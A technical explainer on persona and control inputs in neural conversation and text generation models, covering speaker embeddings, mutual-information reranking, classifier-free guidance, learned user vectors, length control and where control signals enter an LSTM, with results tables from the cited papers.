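A chatbot for small talk has no dialogue act to specify what its reply must convey. It receives a message and has to produce a reply that a person might have given. In 2015 several groups trained encoder–decoder networks for this task on millions of exchanges from Twitter or lines from film subtitles. The replies were often fluent, but *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2016) showed that such a network could give inconsistent answers about itself. A network trained on 25 million Twitter snippets gave Los Angeles as the place where it lived, Madrid as the city and England as the country. It also answered that it was born in Canada, came from England and grew up in Texas. It gave its age as 16 when asked "How old are you?" and 18 when asked "What's your age?"

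Each reply is reasonable on its own. The training data contain answers from many thousands of people, and the decoder searches for the most probable reply to the current message. A small change in the wording of a question can therefore make a different person's answer the most probable. Li and colleagues added a control input to represent the individual speaker, which the network otherwise lacked.

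### One vector per speaker

Li and colleagues define a persona as a mixture of background facts, language habits and ways of interacting with other people. Labelling all this for tens of thousands of Twitter users would have been impractical, so they gave each speaker $i$ a vector $v_i$, called a speaker embedding, and learned its values during training.

An encoder LSTM reads the message, and its final state becomes the starting state of the decoder. At every step the decoder then receives the previous hidden state, the current word vector and the speaker embedding:

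$$\begin{bmatrix} i_t\\ f_t\\ o_t\\ g_t\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}\sigma\\ \sigma\\ \sigma\\ \tanh\end{bmatrix}W\begin{bmatrix}h_{t-1}\\ x_t\\ v_i\end{bmatrix}$$

The rest of the LSTM is unchanged. The speaker embedding is simply concatenated with the other inputs, so it acts as a learned bias that stays constant for the whole reply. The model has no reading gate and doesn't need one, because the speaker's identity applies throughout, whereas slots are dropped once they have been expressed.

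Unlike the entries in a dialogue act vector, which stand for slots that an engineer has named, the numbers in $v_i$ start out random and have no assigned meaning. Training adjusts them through the ordinary word prediction loss. When the network predicts a reply by speaker $i$, the error passes back through $W$ into $v_i$ and moves it in the direction that would have made that speaker's actual words more probable. Every speaker's replies change $W$, but only speaker $i$'s replies change $v_i$. In the Twitter experiment, each of the 74,003 speakers had a vector of 1,000 numbers, so the speaker table held 74 million numbers, more than the 50 million in the word vector table.

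No user's tweets answer every question someone might ask, but the model can draw on similar speakers' replies because training moves those speakers' vectors close together. Li and colleagues give the example of two users who both sound British. One has answered "in the UK" when asked where he lives, and the other has never been asked. Since their vectors are close, $W$ turns them into nearly the same bias, so the network tends to answer "in the UK" for the second user too.

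Sharing answers between similar users fills gaps in each user's data, but it also limits how accurately the vector can represent an individual. The answer about the second user is a guess based on people who write like that user, so it can be typical of the group but wrong for the user. For example, somebody who sounds British may live in Spain, and the vector will not reflect this unless a reply in the training data reveals it.

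### Adding the person addressed

People also adapt to whoever they are talking to. In the television comedy *Friends*, Ross speaks differently to his sister Monica than to Rachel, his on-and-off girlfriend. For such cases Li and colleagues built the Speaker-Addressee Model, which replaces $v_i$ in the decoder with a vector for speaker $i$ talking to speaker $j$:

$$V_{i,j}=\tanh(W_1 v_i+W_2 v_j)$$

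Because $W_1$ and $W_2$ are different matrices, Ross talking to Rachel gets a different vector from Rachel talking to Ross. Thirteen characters make 156 ordered pairs, but the model learns only 13 vectors and two matrices. It can therefore produce a vector for two characters who never talk to each other in the training data, and the reply may be sensible if similar characters do.

The published examples are replies to "Do you love me?" When Emily from *Friends* asks, Sheldon from *The Big Bang Theory* replies "Of course, I love you, Emily", although they are from different series. Chandler tells Monica that he wants to marry her, but he gives Ross and Rachel the same reply, word for word. In several examples, only the addressee's name changes.

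### Choosing a reply that fits the message

Encoder–decoder chatbots also tended to choose replies that fit almost anything, a fault the speaker vector did not remove. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) examined the top-ranked replies from a network trained on film subtitles. For the question "what is your name", "I don't know" had an average log-probability of −0.91, against −1.58 for "My name is John". Probability is divided among the many possible names, so each gets only a small share, while the evasive reply's share is not divided in this way.

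The 2016 system therefore generated a long list of candidates by beam search, with 200 partial replies at a time and at most 20 words each, and reranked them by

$$\log p(R\mid M,v)+\lambda\log p(M\mid R)+\gamma|R|$$

where $M$ is the message, $R$ the reply, $v$ the speaker's vector and $|R|$ the length of the reply. The first term is the usual score. The second comes from a separate network that Li and colleagues trained in reverse, to predict the message from the reply. "I don't know" could follow thousands of messages, so it makes any particular one hard to guess and scores badly. The third term offsets the advantage of short replies, whose probability is the product of fewer factors. A tuning procedure from machine translation chose $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ to give the highest BLEU on development data.

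Bayes' rule shows what the second term does. Leave out the speaker for a moment. Then

$$p(M\mid R)=\frac{p(R\mid M)\,p(M)}{p(R)}$$

and taking logarithms and substituting into the score gives

$$\begin{aligned}
&\log p(R\mid M)+\lambda\left[\log p(R\mid M)+\log p(M)-\log p(R)\right]\\
&\quad=(1+\lambda)\log p(R\mid M)-\lambda\log p(R)+\lambda\log p(M)
\end{aligned}$$

The last term is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Apart from the length term, the rest of the score is $(1+\lambda)\log p(R\mid M)-\lambda\log p(R)$. This strengthens the effect of the message and penalizes replies that are likely whatever the message. The method is named after the (pointwise) mutual information between message and reply, which is the logarithm of $p(R\mid M)/p(R)$.

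Suppose that "I don't know" has probability 0.02 after a question about names and 0.01 in general, while "My name is John" has probability 0.008 after the question and 0.0001 in general. The evasive reply is more probable after the question. With $\lambda=0.5$, the score multiplies each reply's probability after the question by the square root of the ratio of that probability to its general probability. "I don't know" scores $0.02\times\sqrt{2}\approx0.028$ and "My name is John" scores $0.008\times\sqrt{80}\approx0.072$, so the name now ranks higher.

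The derivation is exact only if the two networks are consistent with a single joint probability distribution, and separately trained networks will not quite be. The candidates may also be too similar. Jiwei Li's thesis, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), points out that beam search candidates often differ only in punctuation or small changes in word form, which leaves few distinct replies for the reverse network to rank. The reverse network cannot guide the search itself because it needs a complete reply.

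The 2015 paper had also tried the subtraction directly, scoring replies by $\log p(R\mid M)-\lambda\log p(R)$ while generating them word by word. This sometimes produced ungrammatical text, because a model of general English gives high probability to fluent sentences as well as dull ones, so the subtraction penalizes both. Li and colleagues therefore applied the penalty only to the first few words, which largely determine the rest of the reply. On Twitter data, BLEU rose from 4.31 to 4.86 with direct subtraction and to 5.22 with reranking. The ratio of distinct word pairs to total words generated rose from 10.7% to 17.5% and 27.0%, respectively.

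### The same formula in classifier-free guidance

Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, arrived at the same expression from image generation. They wanted large language models to follow a prompt $c$ more closely, and changed the probability of each next token to

$$\log\hat P(w_t\mid w_{<t},c)=\log P(w_t\mid w_{<t})+\omega\left[\log P(w_t\mid w_{<t},c)-\log P(w_t\mid w_{<t})\right]$$

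up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Here $w_{<t}$ stands for the tokens written so far, and $\omega$ is the guidance strength. Collecting terms gives $\omega\log P(w_t\mid w_{<t},c)-(\omega-1)\log P(w_t\mid w_{<t})$. With $\omega=1+\lambda$ this has the form of the 2016 reranking score.

Reranking compares finished replies, whereas guidance changes every token choice and so can produce texts that beam search would never have found. Guidance also rescales the probabilities at each step, so the two methods would not give exactly the same ranking of whole texts. Guidance needs no reverse network, but it runs the same language model twice per token, once with the prompt and once without, which takes about double the computation.

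The comparison also exposes a gap in the 2016 score. The reverse network had no information about speakers. With the speaker put back in, the score becomes

$$\log p(R\mid M,v)+\lambda\log p(R\mid M)-\lambda\log p(R)$$

so the extra weight goes to the message and none of it to the persona. To strengthen the persona, the second term would have to be $\lambda\log p(v\mid M,R)$, from a network that guesses the author of a reply. By the same use of Bayes' rule, that score would equal $(1+\lambda)\log p(R\mid M,v)-\lambda\log p(R\mid M)$, which rewards what this speaker would say and other people would not.

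Sanchez and colleagues tested something close to this. They subtracted the model's predictions under its default instruction, rather than under an empty prompt, and used an edited instruction, such as one asking for a sad response, as $c$. This gives extra weight only to the difference between the two instructions. People compared the results with ordinary output from the same chatbot in a blind test with 611 votes. At a strength of 3 ($\lambda=2$), they judged that the guided reply followed the instruction better in 75% of cases, with no loss of relevance to the user's question. Relevance fell at strengths of 4 and above, so too much subtraction can harm the output of large models, as it did in the word-by-word version of 2015. Too much guidance also hurt a small code-writing model, which solved 11.0% of problems at the first attempt without guidance, 11.8% at a strength of 1.1, and 8.6%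 at a strength of 2.

### Results on Twitter and television scripts

For the persona experiments on Twitter data, Li and colleagues selected 74,003 users who had taken part in at least 60 exchanges during the first half of 2012, and obtained 24.7 million sequences of context, message and reply. The test conversations came from the same users in the following three months, so the experiment measures how well a vector predicts new replies by users in the training data. They deliberately used only one reference reply per test message, because replies by other people would have mixed several personas.

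The scripts of *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory* provided 69,565 turns by 13 main characters. This was too little text for learning conversation, so Li and colleagues first trained a network without speaker vectors on more than 60 million subtitle lines, then added the vectors and continued training on the scripts. They could test the Speaker-Addressee Model only on the scripts because the Twitter data did not identify who wrote the messages.

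| Data | Model | Perplexity | BLEU | BLEU with reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | No speaker vector | 47.2 | 0.92 | 1.41 |
| Twitter | Speaker Model | 42.2 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| Television | No speaker vector | 27.3 | 1.60 | 1.70 |
| Television | Speaker Model | 25.4 | 1.82 | 1.90 |
| Television | Speaker-Addressee Model | 25.0 | 1.83 | 1.88 |

The 10.6% fall in perplexity on Twitter means that, over a ten-token reply, the model gives the words the person actually wrote about three times the probability on average. A star rating had lowered the perplexity of Jaech and Ostendorf's review model by less than 1%. Part of the Twitter improvement may come from habits such as favourite greetings, emoticons or abbreviations, since perplexity counts every token equally and doesn't show which ones became easier to predict.

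The BLEU scores are very low on a 100-point scale because a tweet can have many good replies, and the test compares each output with only one. On another Twitter test set, with up to ten references per message, human replies scored 6.08 and the network without speaker vectors scored 5.82, although the human replies had one fewer reference to match. Since BLEU barely separates human replies from a chatbot's, small differences in BLEU are weak evidence that one chatbot is better than another.

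The paper reports the improvement with reranking, from 1.41 to 1.66, as 11.7%, but those scores work out to 17.7%. The difference affects the paper's conclusion that speaker vectors help more without reranking, where the gain is 21.7%. With the corrected percentage, the two gains are similar, and the absolute gain is slightly larger with reranking (0.25 points against 0.20). Reranking alone raised the score by 0.49 points, more than twice as much as the speaker vector alone. Some of that increase may come from the length term, because its weight was tuned to maximize BLEU, which penalizes short outputs.

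On the television scripts, conditioning on the addressee as well as the speaker lowered perplexity slightly further and barely changed BLEU. Li and colleagues suspect there was too little data to learn how each pair of characters interacts.

With speaker vectors for ten users drawn at random, the network's sample answers to a question about their home town included Manchester, Liverpool, Texas and Los Angeles, whereas the network without them always produced Canada. Replies for four users gave four different jobs: in retail, in a café, at a petrol station and in customer service. Most of the home towns were English, and Li and colleagues note that British users seem to be over-represented in the data.

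### Does the persona stay consistent?

Li and colleagues tested whether the Speaker Model's answers were consistent with each other, since judges cannot know where a stranger on Twitter really lives. They wrote 24 pairs of questions, such as which country and which city someone lives in. "England" and "London" would be consistent answers, but "UK" and "Chicago" would not. The model answered each pair as 20 randomly selected users, giving 480 pairs of answers, and the network without speaker vectors provided answers for comparison. Five judges saw the two systems' answers side by side and decided which system was more consistent, and by how much.

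After ties were dropped, the Speaker Model won 56.7% of the comparisons. It was the clear winner in 6.1% of cases and the other network in 1.6%, so in more than 90% of cases neither system was clearly more consistent. The thesis reports mean scores of 1.33 against 0.99 out of 5, and describes the answers as the top 20 for each question pair instead of those of randomly selected users.

Consistency is also easier to achieve than accuracy. A network that always produced answers describing an 18-year-old from London would do very well on this test whatever vector it received. Li and colleagues make a similar point about their comparison system, that "I'm not pregnant" is a safe consensus answer for 70,000 people, while "I'm pregnant" fits only a speaker who elsewhere says she is a woman.

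Of the two personas that the paper prints in detail, only one gives consistent answers. It comes from England, lives in London, studied business and is 18. The other says it lives in Jakarta and in Indonesia, which match, but answers "England, you?" when asked where it comes from. It also gives two different subjects, business and psychology, and two different ages, 18 and then 16.

The network without speaker vectors had also answered this question with "England, you?" Li and colleagues describe their model as a trade-off between a persona and a general conversation model, and here the general model had more influence. The speaker vector makes Indonesian answers more likely, but "England, you?" still comes first if the general preference for it after this exact question is strong enough. The network also received each test question as a separate message, so it had no record that it had just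 given its age as 18, and the training loss does not compare one answer with another.

### Speakers the network has never seen

Li and colleagues hoped eventually to imitate any individual in conversation from that person's profile, but a lookup table cannot do this because it has no row for a new user. Companies that want a chatbot to sound like their support staff may also have few recorded conversations to train it on.

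Luan, Brockett and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning for Speaker-Role Adaptation in Neural Conversation Models*, used people's ordinary Twitter posts, which are far more plentiful than their conversations. They took about 10,000 posts from each of 20 people and kept those people's conversations for testing. They first trained a network with speaker vectors on 4 million exchanges among 7,000 other users. Then they gave the 20 newcomers random vectors and alternated between training the network to reply to messages in the general data and training it to reproduce a newcomer's post given as input. The two tasks had separate encoders but shared a decoder, so what the decoder learned from the posts carried over to conversation.

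Perplexity on the newcomers' replies fell from 61.2 to 43.2, and BLEU rose from 1.31 to 2.25. The comparison system had never seen any text by the newcomers, so these gains reflect access to their posts more than the use of speaker vectors. A better test of the vectors is the comparison with a variant that used a separate network for each person instead. That variant reached a lower perplexity, 39.8, but a BLEU of only 1.69. Luan and colleagues suggest that the vectors helped to separate a person's habits from general English.

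The gains were largest for people with a distinctive style or role, such as the one among the 20 who worked in technical support. When a customer reported repeatedly landing on the login page, the comparison system replied "Ah, ok. Thanks for the info", while the adapted system's reply expressed sympathy and asked about clearing cookies. There was little improvement for people who mostly chatted about their day. In another test, judges read five of a person's tweets and guessed which system's reply came from the same author. They favoured the adapted system only slightly, with average scores of 0.514 against 0.486. The difference was significant (p = 0.026), but five tweets may be too few to recognize someone by.

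*Dialogue History Matters! Personalized Response Selection in Multi-turn Retrieval-based Chatbots* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that persona embeddings brought "little benefit" for the extra computation when a chatbot could already use the replying user's earlier messages. The chatbot didn't write replies but had to pick the right one from ten candidates. Using up to 100 earlier messages raised its accuracy on a technical support forum from 68.7% to 78.2%, and using 50 raised it on the Chinese platform Weibo from 67.7% to 74.5%. Adding persona embeddings changed these figures to 77.8% and 74.6% at best. Larger embeddings made the results slightly worse, as did giving embeddings to users who appeared only four or five times.

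This result is weaker evidence against the Speaker Model than it may appear, because the vectors described the person being answered, and the system already had the replying user's own messages. The experiment is therefore closer to the Speaker-Addressee Model, which had also shown little gain on the television scripts. It does suggest that a system can do well by taking a user's past messages directly as input when they are available.

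### Learned user vectors for large language models

Large language models made both options cheaper. They can read a user's history or profile as ordinary text, and they can also take a learned vector without any change to their weights. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, turns its input into a sequence of word vectors. A "soft prompt" puts extra vectors at the front of this sequence that correspond to no word, and every later token can draw on them. Training adjusts only these vectors. *Personalized Language Model Learning on Text Data Without User Identifiers* (2025) describes the simplest version, in which user $n$'s own device learns a vector $u_n$ from that user's data $D_n$:

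$$\min_{u_n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_n}\ell\big(h([u_n;x]),\,y\big)$$

Here $h$ is the language model, which can stay frozen, and $\ell$ is the loss for the target text $y$ after input $x$. As in the 2016 model, each person has a vector learned from prediction errors. But the system can now add a new user by learning one more vector, without changing the network or anyone else's vector.

Several systems from 2026 develop this idea. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) has a table with one row per user, much like Li and colleagues' table of speakers, except that each row unfolds into a series of vectors placed before the input. A second set of vectors, computed from the user's records for the question at hand, goes in with them. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) instead shares one set of prompt vectors among all users and multiplies each vector by a number specific to the user, so that for user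 $u$ the $k$-th vector $p_k$ becomes $z_{u,k}\,p_k$. With 20 prompt vectors of 4,096 numbers each, a user then takes 20 numbers instead of 81,920. An encoder computes them from the user's preferences, so a newcomer needs no separate training. *Personality Latents* (2026) stays closer to the Speaker Model. It optimizes a free vector for each person through a frozen language model, using the person's own writing, and adapters then make the same vector usable in different models. Its tests concern personality, whereas most related work predicts preferences. (The "persona vectors" that researchers have found in the activations of large models are a separate matter, since they describe a trait and not a user.)

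The idea of neighbouring speakers also persists in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which describes users with similar preferences as occupying nearby regions of the embedding space. As an alternative, the paper describes putting preferences and past interactions into the context as text, which requires no training and becomes more practical as models accept longer inputs.

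The clearest advantage of vectors over text is that they use less memory. In *Latent Personal Memory*, Das, Amballa and colleagues (2026) compress a user's history into a small matrix, from which a shared network produces soft prompts suited to the current input. On a personal-memory benchmark, this reduced the memory the model needs for its context by a factor of more than 64. With histories of 128,000 tokens, it also gave better answers than supplying the full text. However, the comparison was with an unedited history, and a short written profile would save most of the same memory.

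*Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (Tan, Zhai et al., 2026) compares user vectors with text profiles. Vectors usually rank products well because they can be checked against the user's next purchase. But they mix lasting preferences with incidental behaviour, and people can't read them. Profiles are readable but hard to optimize, because a person can be described in many valid ways and there is no single correct description to train on.

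Tan and colleagues' system trains a language model to write profiles of shoppers. The model writes several profiles of a shopper, and a frozen embedding model turns each into a vector. A profile earns a higher reward the closer its vector lies to the next product the shopper chose and the farther it lies from other products. A second reward depends on whether the language model can pick that product from a list after reading the profile. Tan and colleagues trained the system on clothing purchases and tested it on books, electronics, sports goods and local businesses, where it outperformed strong competing methods. A language model also predicted a user's next choice or rating better from the profiles than from raw histories.

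These tests measure taste, so they leave open whether a profile can capture someone's way of writing as well as a vector can. Habits of punctuation and rhythm are hard to put into words, so a vector or samples of the person's own text suit them better. A profile is better for facts because its errors are easier to correct. If it gives a 16-year-old user's age as 18, anyone can find and fix the mistake, whereas the same error in a vector is spread over hundreds of numbers. A vector also has to come from existing text, so it is of little use for an invented character. The Persona-Chat dataset (2018) instead describes each speaker in a few written sentences.

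## Where and how often the control input is fed in (2015–2017)

The SC-LSTM and the Speaker Model both feed the control input to the decoder at every token, whereas early captioning systems supplied it once, before the first word. The choice affects how long the input influences the output and how easily the network can generate text without using it. From 2015 to 2017, several groups tested different designs on beer reviews, headlines, restaurant dialogues and emotional chat.

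### The same input at every character

Lipton and colleagues repeated the control input at every character of each beer review. Users of the website BeerAdvocate usually discuss a beer's appearance, smell, taste, texture and drinkability in that order, but mark the sections differently. One writes "A:" before the remarks on appearance, another uses a hyphen, and a third spells out the heading. For the experiments with authors and beers, Lipton and colleagues kept only those with at least 190 reviews each. That left nearly 1,000 authors, with 242,000 reviews for training and 27,000 for testing. The table shows perplexity per character on the test reviews.

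| Control input | Mean perplexity | Median perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.23 | 2.22 |
| Star rating | 2.94 | 2.07 |
| Beer | 4.48 | 2.17 |
| Author | 2.26 | 2.03 |
| Author and beer | 2.25 | 1.98 |

Adding the author's identity almost halves the mean perplexity but lowers the median by less than a tenth. The two results differ because perplexity is computed separately for each review and has a minimum of 1 but no maximum. If 99 reviews out of 100 have a perplexity of 2.2 and the other has 200, the median is 2.2 and the mean is about 4.2. A few reviews that the plain model predicts very badly could account for its high mean. Adding the author's identity removes most of this excess, perhaps because the worst reviews have a layout that is rare on the site but normal for their author.

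Knowing the beer lowered the median slightly but raised the mean, so typical reviews became easier to predict and some of the hardest ones became harder. Lipton and colleagues had expected the beer to help more than the rating, since the beer determines the category and gives a good hint of the rating.

### Running the generator backwards

Perplexity does not show what the network has learned about each author. To find out, Lipton and colleagues ran the generator backwards, from a text to its control input. By Bayes' rule, the most probable control input for a given text is

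$$\hat c=\arg\max_c\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},c)+\log P(c)\right]$$

The program feeds the review through the network once for each author and picks the author under whom the review is most probable. This requires no further training but takes about 1,000 runs per review.

The method can detect influences that barely change the perplexity, because small per-character differences multiply over a long text. For example, if a 500-character review has a perplexity of 2.0 under one author and 2.1 under another, it is $(2.1/2.0)^{500}$, or about 40 billion, times as probable under the first.

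Lipton and colleagues compared the results with those of a conventional classifier, a logistic regression trained for each task on words and short phrases.

| What to identify | Generator run backwards | Conventional classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Author | 91.9% | 91.3% |
| Beer | 12.8% | 24.3% |
| Category (out of five) | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| Positive or negative | 78.7% | 91.7% |

(The category figure follows from the paper's table of individual predictions, although its text gives 89.9%.)

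The generator identified authors as well as the classifier did, but part of this success probably comes from layout. A network can recognise someone who always spells out "Appearance:" without learning anything about that person's taste. In one published example, the network writes as the user Mosstrooper about a wheat beer, a pairing that was not in the training data. It reproduces Mosstrooper's headings and mentions citrus and wheat, as the real review does. But the real review compares the smell to kitchen cleaner, while the generated one recommends the beer for a warm day.

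The conventional classifier identified the right beer almost twice as often as the generator, so the reviews contained clues that the generator did not use. On sentiment, the generator misclassified 206 of 500 negative reviews as positive but only 7 of 500 positive reviews as negative, while the classifier made 41 and 42 such errors. In those 206 cases, the generator gave the negative review a higher probability when the rating input was high than when it was low. Lipton and colleagues do not explain this bias, but one possible cause is a shortage of bad reviews among popular beers.

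The network did learn some of the language of criticism. When Lipton and colleagues recalculated the most probable rating after each letter, it turned negative at the "f" of "awful", where the word can no longer become "awesome". Adding "not" lowered the rating of "this beer is great" and raised that of "this beer is bad".

### Once or at every step

Lipton and colleagues argued for repeating the control input but did not report a version that received it only at the start. Ouyang, Lawlor and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Improving Explainable Recommendations with Synthetic Reviews* (2018), using Amazon book reviews that averaged 216 characters. Their networks received the author, the book, the star rating and the share of readers who had voted the review helpful. One network received this information at every character. Another used it only to set the decoder's initial state.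 A third also set the initial state this way but added an attention mechanism, which let it consult the information again before each output.

Ouyang and colleagues then measured the correlation between the star rating and the sentiment of the generated review. It was 0.80 with repetition, 0.51 with the initial state alone and 0.48 with attention. In a second set of runs, labelled "helpful", the order was the same but repetition's lead was smaller (0.74, 0.63 and 0.58). Repetition may not explain the whole difference, because the networks also encoded the information in different ways. The correlation was only 0.45 for reviews that people wrote, so a high correlation is not a sign of good writing. It shows that the network with repetition expressed the rating more bluntly than real reviewers do.

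Repeating the input at every step matters less when the texts are short. *Where to put the Image in an Image Caption Generator* (Tanti, Gatt and Camilleri, 2017) tested four ways to give a recurrent network a picture: as its initial state, as a first "word", alongside every word, or only after the recurrent layer, just before the output. Quality scores were close throughout, and on the largest dataset, where captions average about ten words, supplying the picture with every word did slightly worse than the other methods. It also produced more captions identical to one in the training data (63%, against 52% with the initial state and 41% with the picture added after the recurrent layer).

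Tanti and colleagues tested whether the picture's influence fades by feeding 20-word captions to the trained networks, replacing the picture with a random one, and measuring how much this changed the vector that goes to the output layer. The change shrank as the caption went on when the picture had entered only at the start. It stayed larger when the picture was supplied at every word, though it also tended to decline. It was largest, and constant, when the picture entered after the recurrent layer. That design guarantees this result because the vector contains the picture's own numbers, so the result does not prove that the picture had more effect on the words.

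### A length to use up

A rating applies to the whole review, but the space left under a length limit shrinks as the text grows. After 40 bytes of a 50-byte headline (a byte is roughly one letter), 10 remain. In *Controlling Output Length in Neural Encoder-Decoders*, Kikuchi, Neubig and colleagues (2016) compared a network that has to track the remaining length itself with one that receives it at every step. They trained both on 3.6 million pairs of a news story's opening sentence and its headline. An ordinary network trained on the same data wrote headlines averaging 38 bytes, while the human-written ones averaged 51.

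Their LenInit method supplies the desired length $\ell$ once, in the decoder's initial memory cell:

$$s_0=\ell\,b$$

Here $b$ is a learned vector, so requesting twice the length doubles every number in the cell. An LSTM can learn to subtract from the cell at each word and to produce the end marker when little is left. It can subtract more for a long word than for a short one.

In the LenEmb method, a program does the counting:

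$$\ell_1=\ell,\qquad \ell_{t+1}=\max\bigl(0,\ \ell_t-\text{bytes}(w_t)\bigr)$$

Each possible value of $\ell_t$ has its own learned vector, which enters the LSTM along with the current word. As with the hand-set switch in the first Cambridge system, an exact rule outside the network updates the control input. This works only for properties that a program can count.

Kikuchi and colleagues also tried two methods that leave the network unchanged and control the search. One forbids the end marker until the text reaches the limit, and the other discards candidates outside a permitted length range. They tested all four methods on 500 news stories with four human summaries each. The table shows ROUGE-1, the percentage of words in the human summaries that also appear in the output. For a fair comparison, the two trained methods also had to keep strictly to the limit.

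| Method | 30 bytes | 50 bytes | 75 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| End marker forbidden until the limit | 14.34 | 20.00 | 25.87 |
| Candidates outside the range discarded | 13.83 | 20.08 | 26.01 |
| Length set once (LenInit) | 14.31 | 20.87 | 25.87 |
| Countdown at every step (LenEmb) | 14.23 | 20.78 | 26.73 |

At 50 bytes, both search methods scored significantly below the best trained method. At 75 bytes, the countdown did best, but its lead over LenInit was not significant. The trained methods had no advantage at 30 bytes, which Kikuchi and colleagues attribute to a lack of suitable training examples. Headlines in the training data were about 30% as long as the opening sentence, while a 30-byte limit required about 15%.

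Both trained methods kept close to the requested length even without a strict limit. In one example with a requested length of 30 bytes, LenInit's final beam search candidates were 28 to 32 bytes long, while the ordinary network's were 32 to 57. So the LSTM could keep track of the length in its own memory over a headline of about ten words. But a headline can reach the requested length without enough content to fill it. When asked for 75 bytes, LenEmb wrote that "at least two bird flu patients test positive for bird flu".

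Later work treated how often the signal is fed in and where it enters as separate choices. One model in *Controllable Length Control Neural Encoder-Decoder via Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds the countdown directly to the memory cell at each step. In *Positional Encoding to Control Output Sequence Length*, Takase and Okazaki (2019) put the length into the signal that gives a transformer each token's position. Both of Kikuchi's approaches have counterparts in large language models. The prompt in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) makes the model write out a countdown as it generates text, and *How Much is Left?* (2026) finds an estimate of the remaining length in the model's internal activations.

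### Hidden layer, memory cell or output

The best place for the control input depends on what it changes in the text. Jaech and Ostendorf (2017), in *Improving Context Aware Language Models*, trained a character-level network on tweets in nine languages, with the language as the control input, and then used it to infer the language of new tweets. With the control input only at the output layer, the network was right 49.7% of the time. Feeding the input into the hidden layer as well raised this to 91.4%. At the output layer, the input only makes a fixed adjustment to each letter's score, which is of limited use because languages share most of their letters but combine them differently.

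In transcripts of the US Supreme Court, many differences between cases are in single words, such as the names of the parties. On these transcripts, adjusting the output separately for each combination of a word with a case, speaker or role gave a perplexity of 31.2, compared with 32.7 for the standard method of feeding a compact vector into both layers. It also raised the network's accuracy at identifying which of eleven justices was speaking from 25.4% to 29.6%.

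The tweets also show an extreme gap between perplexity and control. The network whose control input also multiplied the hidden layer's weights identified languages best, with 94.2% accuracy, but its perplexity of 6.54 was worse than the 6.44 of a network without any control input. No version lowered perplexity by as much as 5%, because a plain LSTM can identify the language from the first few letters. Jaech and Ostendorf conclude that a control input is unlikely to help prediction when the text already reveals the same information.

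Such overlap can also weaken a control input during training, when it competes with the preceding words for influence on the prediction. Wen, Gašić and colleagues (2016) studied this competition in *Conditional Generation and Snapshot Learning in Neural Dialogue Systems*, using a system that helps users find a restaurant in Cambridge. The system's control input was a vector $m$ rather than a handwritten dialogue act. Other parts of the network computed $m$ from the user's sentence, the number of matching restaurants in a database, and estimates of what the user had asked for.

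Wen and colleagues compared three ways to feed $m$ into the LSTM. The "language model" type concatenates it with the word vector and the previous hidden state at every step, as the Speaker Model does. The "memory" type adds it to the memory cell through a reading gate $r_t$:

$$s_t=f_t\odot s_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t+r_t\odot m,\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(s_t)$$

The "hybrid" type keeps it out of the cell and adds it just before the output:

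$$s_t=f_t\odot s_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(s_t)+r_t\odot m$$

In both gated types, the candidate content $g_t$ depends only on the word vector and the previous hidden state, while the gates also take $m$ as input. The reading gate multiplies the full vector $m$ at each step, whereas the gate in the original SC-LSTM multiplies what remains of it after earlier steps, so the new gate can close at one word and reopen at the next. The hybrid design is based on the assumption that the cell doesn't need to store information that is available at every step. Some of this information still reaches the cell because $h_t$ is an input to the next step.

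The test measured task success, the share of dialogues in which the system offered a suitable restaurant and answered all the user's questions. It also measured how many of the placeholders in the generated replies also appeared in the human replies. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for ordinary training and the second is for training with an addition called snapshot learning.

| Type | Task success | Matching placeholders | BLEU |
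|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 74.5% / 76.5% | 57.4% / 61.2% | 22.7 / 24.0 |
| Memory | 75.5% / 77.5% | 59.2% / 61.3% | 23.1 / 24.3 |
| Hybrid | 76.1% / 79.2% | 52.4% / 60.6% | 21.2 / 23.7 |

With ordinary training, the hybrid type had the highest task success but the lowest BLEU. Wen and colleagues attribute this to competition between the control vector and the words. They argue that keeping the two apart in the network makes the vector more useful, but that processing them together makes the network a better language model, so its replies are closer to those of the human operators. The differences in success are small, however. The test set had about 135 dialogues, so one percentage point is little more than one dialogue, although each figure is an average over ten networks. The system also predicted replies within recorded dialogues and did not talk to live users.

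### Supervising the control vector

In ordinary training, the control vector improves only through errors in the predicted words, and this signal is weak when the network already predicts well from the preceding words. Snapshot learning gives some of the vector's entries their own targets. At each step $t$, a program sets a label $\Upsilon_{t,k}$ to 1 if a certain placeholder appears later in the human reply and to 0 otherwise. Another label records whether the system has already offered a restaurant. The labels require no extra annotation because they come from placeholders already in the data.

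The entries of $m$ lie between −1 and 1, so the program first rescales them to $\tilde m=(m+1)/2$. The added loss is the cross-entropy between labels and entries:

$$L_{\text{snap}}=-\sum_t\sum_k\left[\Upsilon_{t,k}\log\tilde m_{t,k}+(1-\Upsilon_{t,k})\log(1-\tilde m_{t,k})\right]$$

Suppose the reply is "NAME serves FOOD food". The label for FOOD is 1 until the word FOOD has appeared and 0 afterwards. If the list's entry for FOOD is 0.9 before that point, it adds only 0.11 to the loss at each step, but if it stays at 0.9 afterwards, it adds 2.3. Snapshot learning thus gives the list a target state at every word, whereas the SC-LSTM's extra loss only penalized the list for not being empty at the end or for emptying too abruptly.

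An entry can follow such changing labels only if the vector changes during the reply. The vector is fixed in the systems in the table, so their labels stayed the same for the whole reply. Wen and colleagues also built versions with attention, which recompute $m$ at each word with different weights on the things the user may have asked for. In these versions, individual entries switched off as the network wrote the corresponding placeholder.

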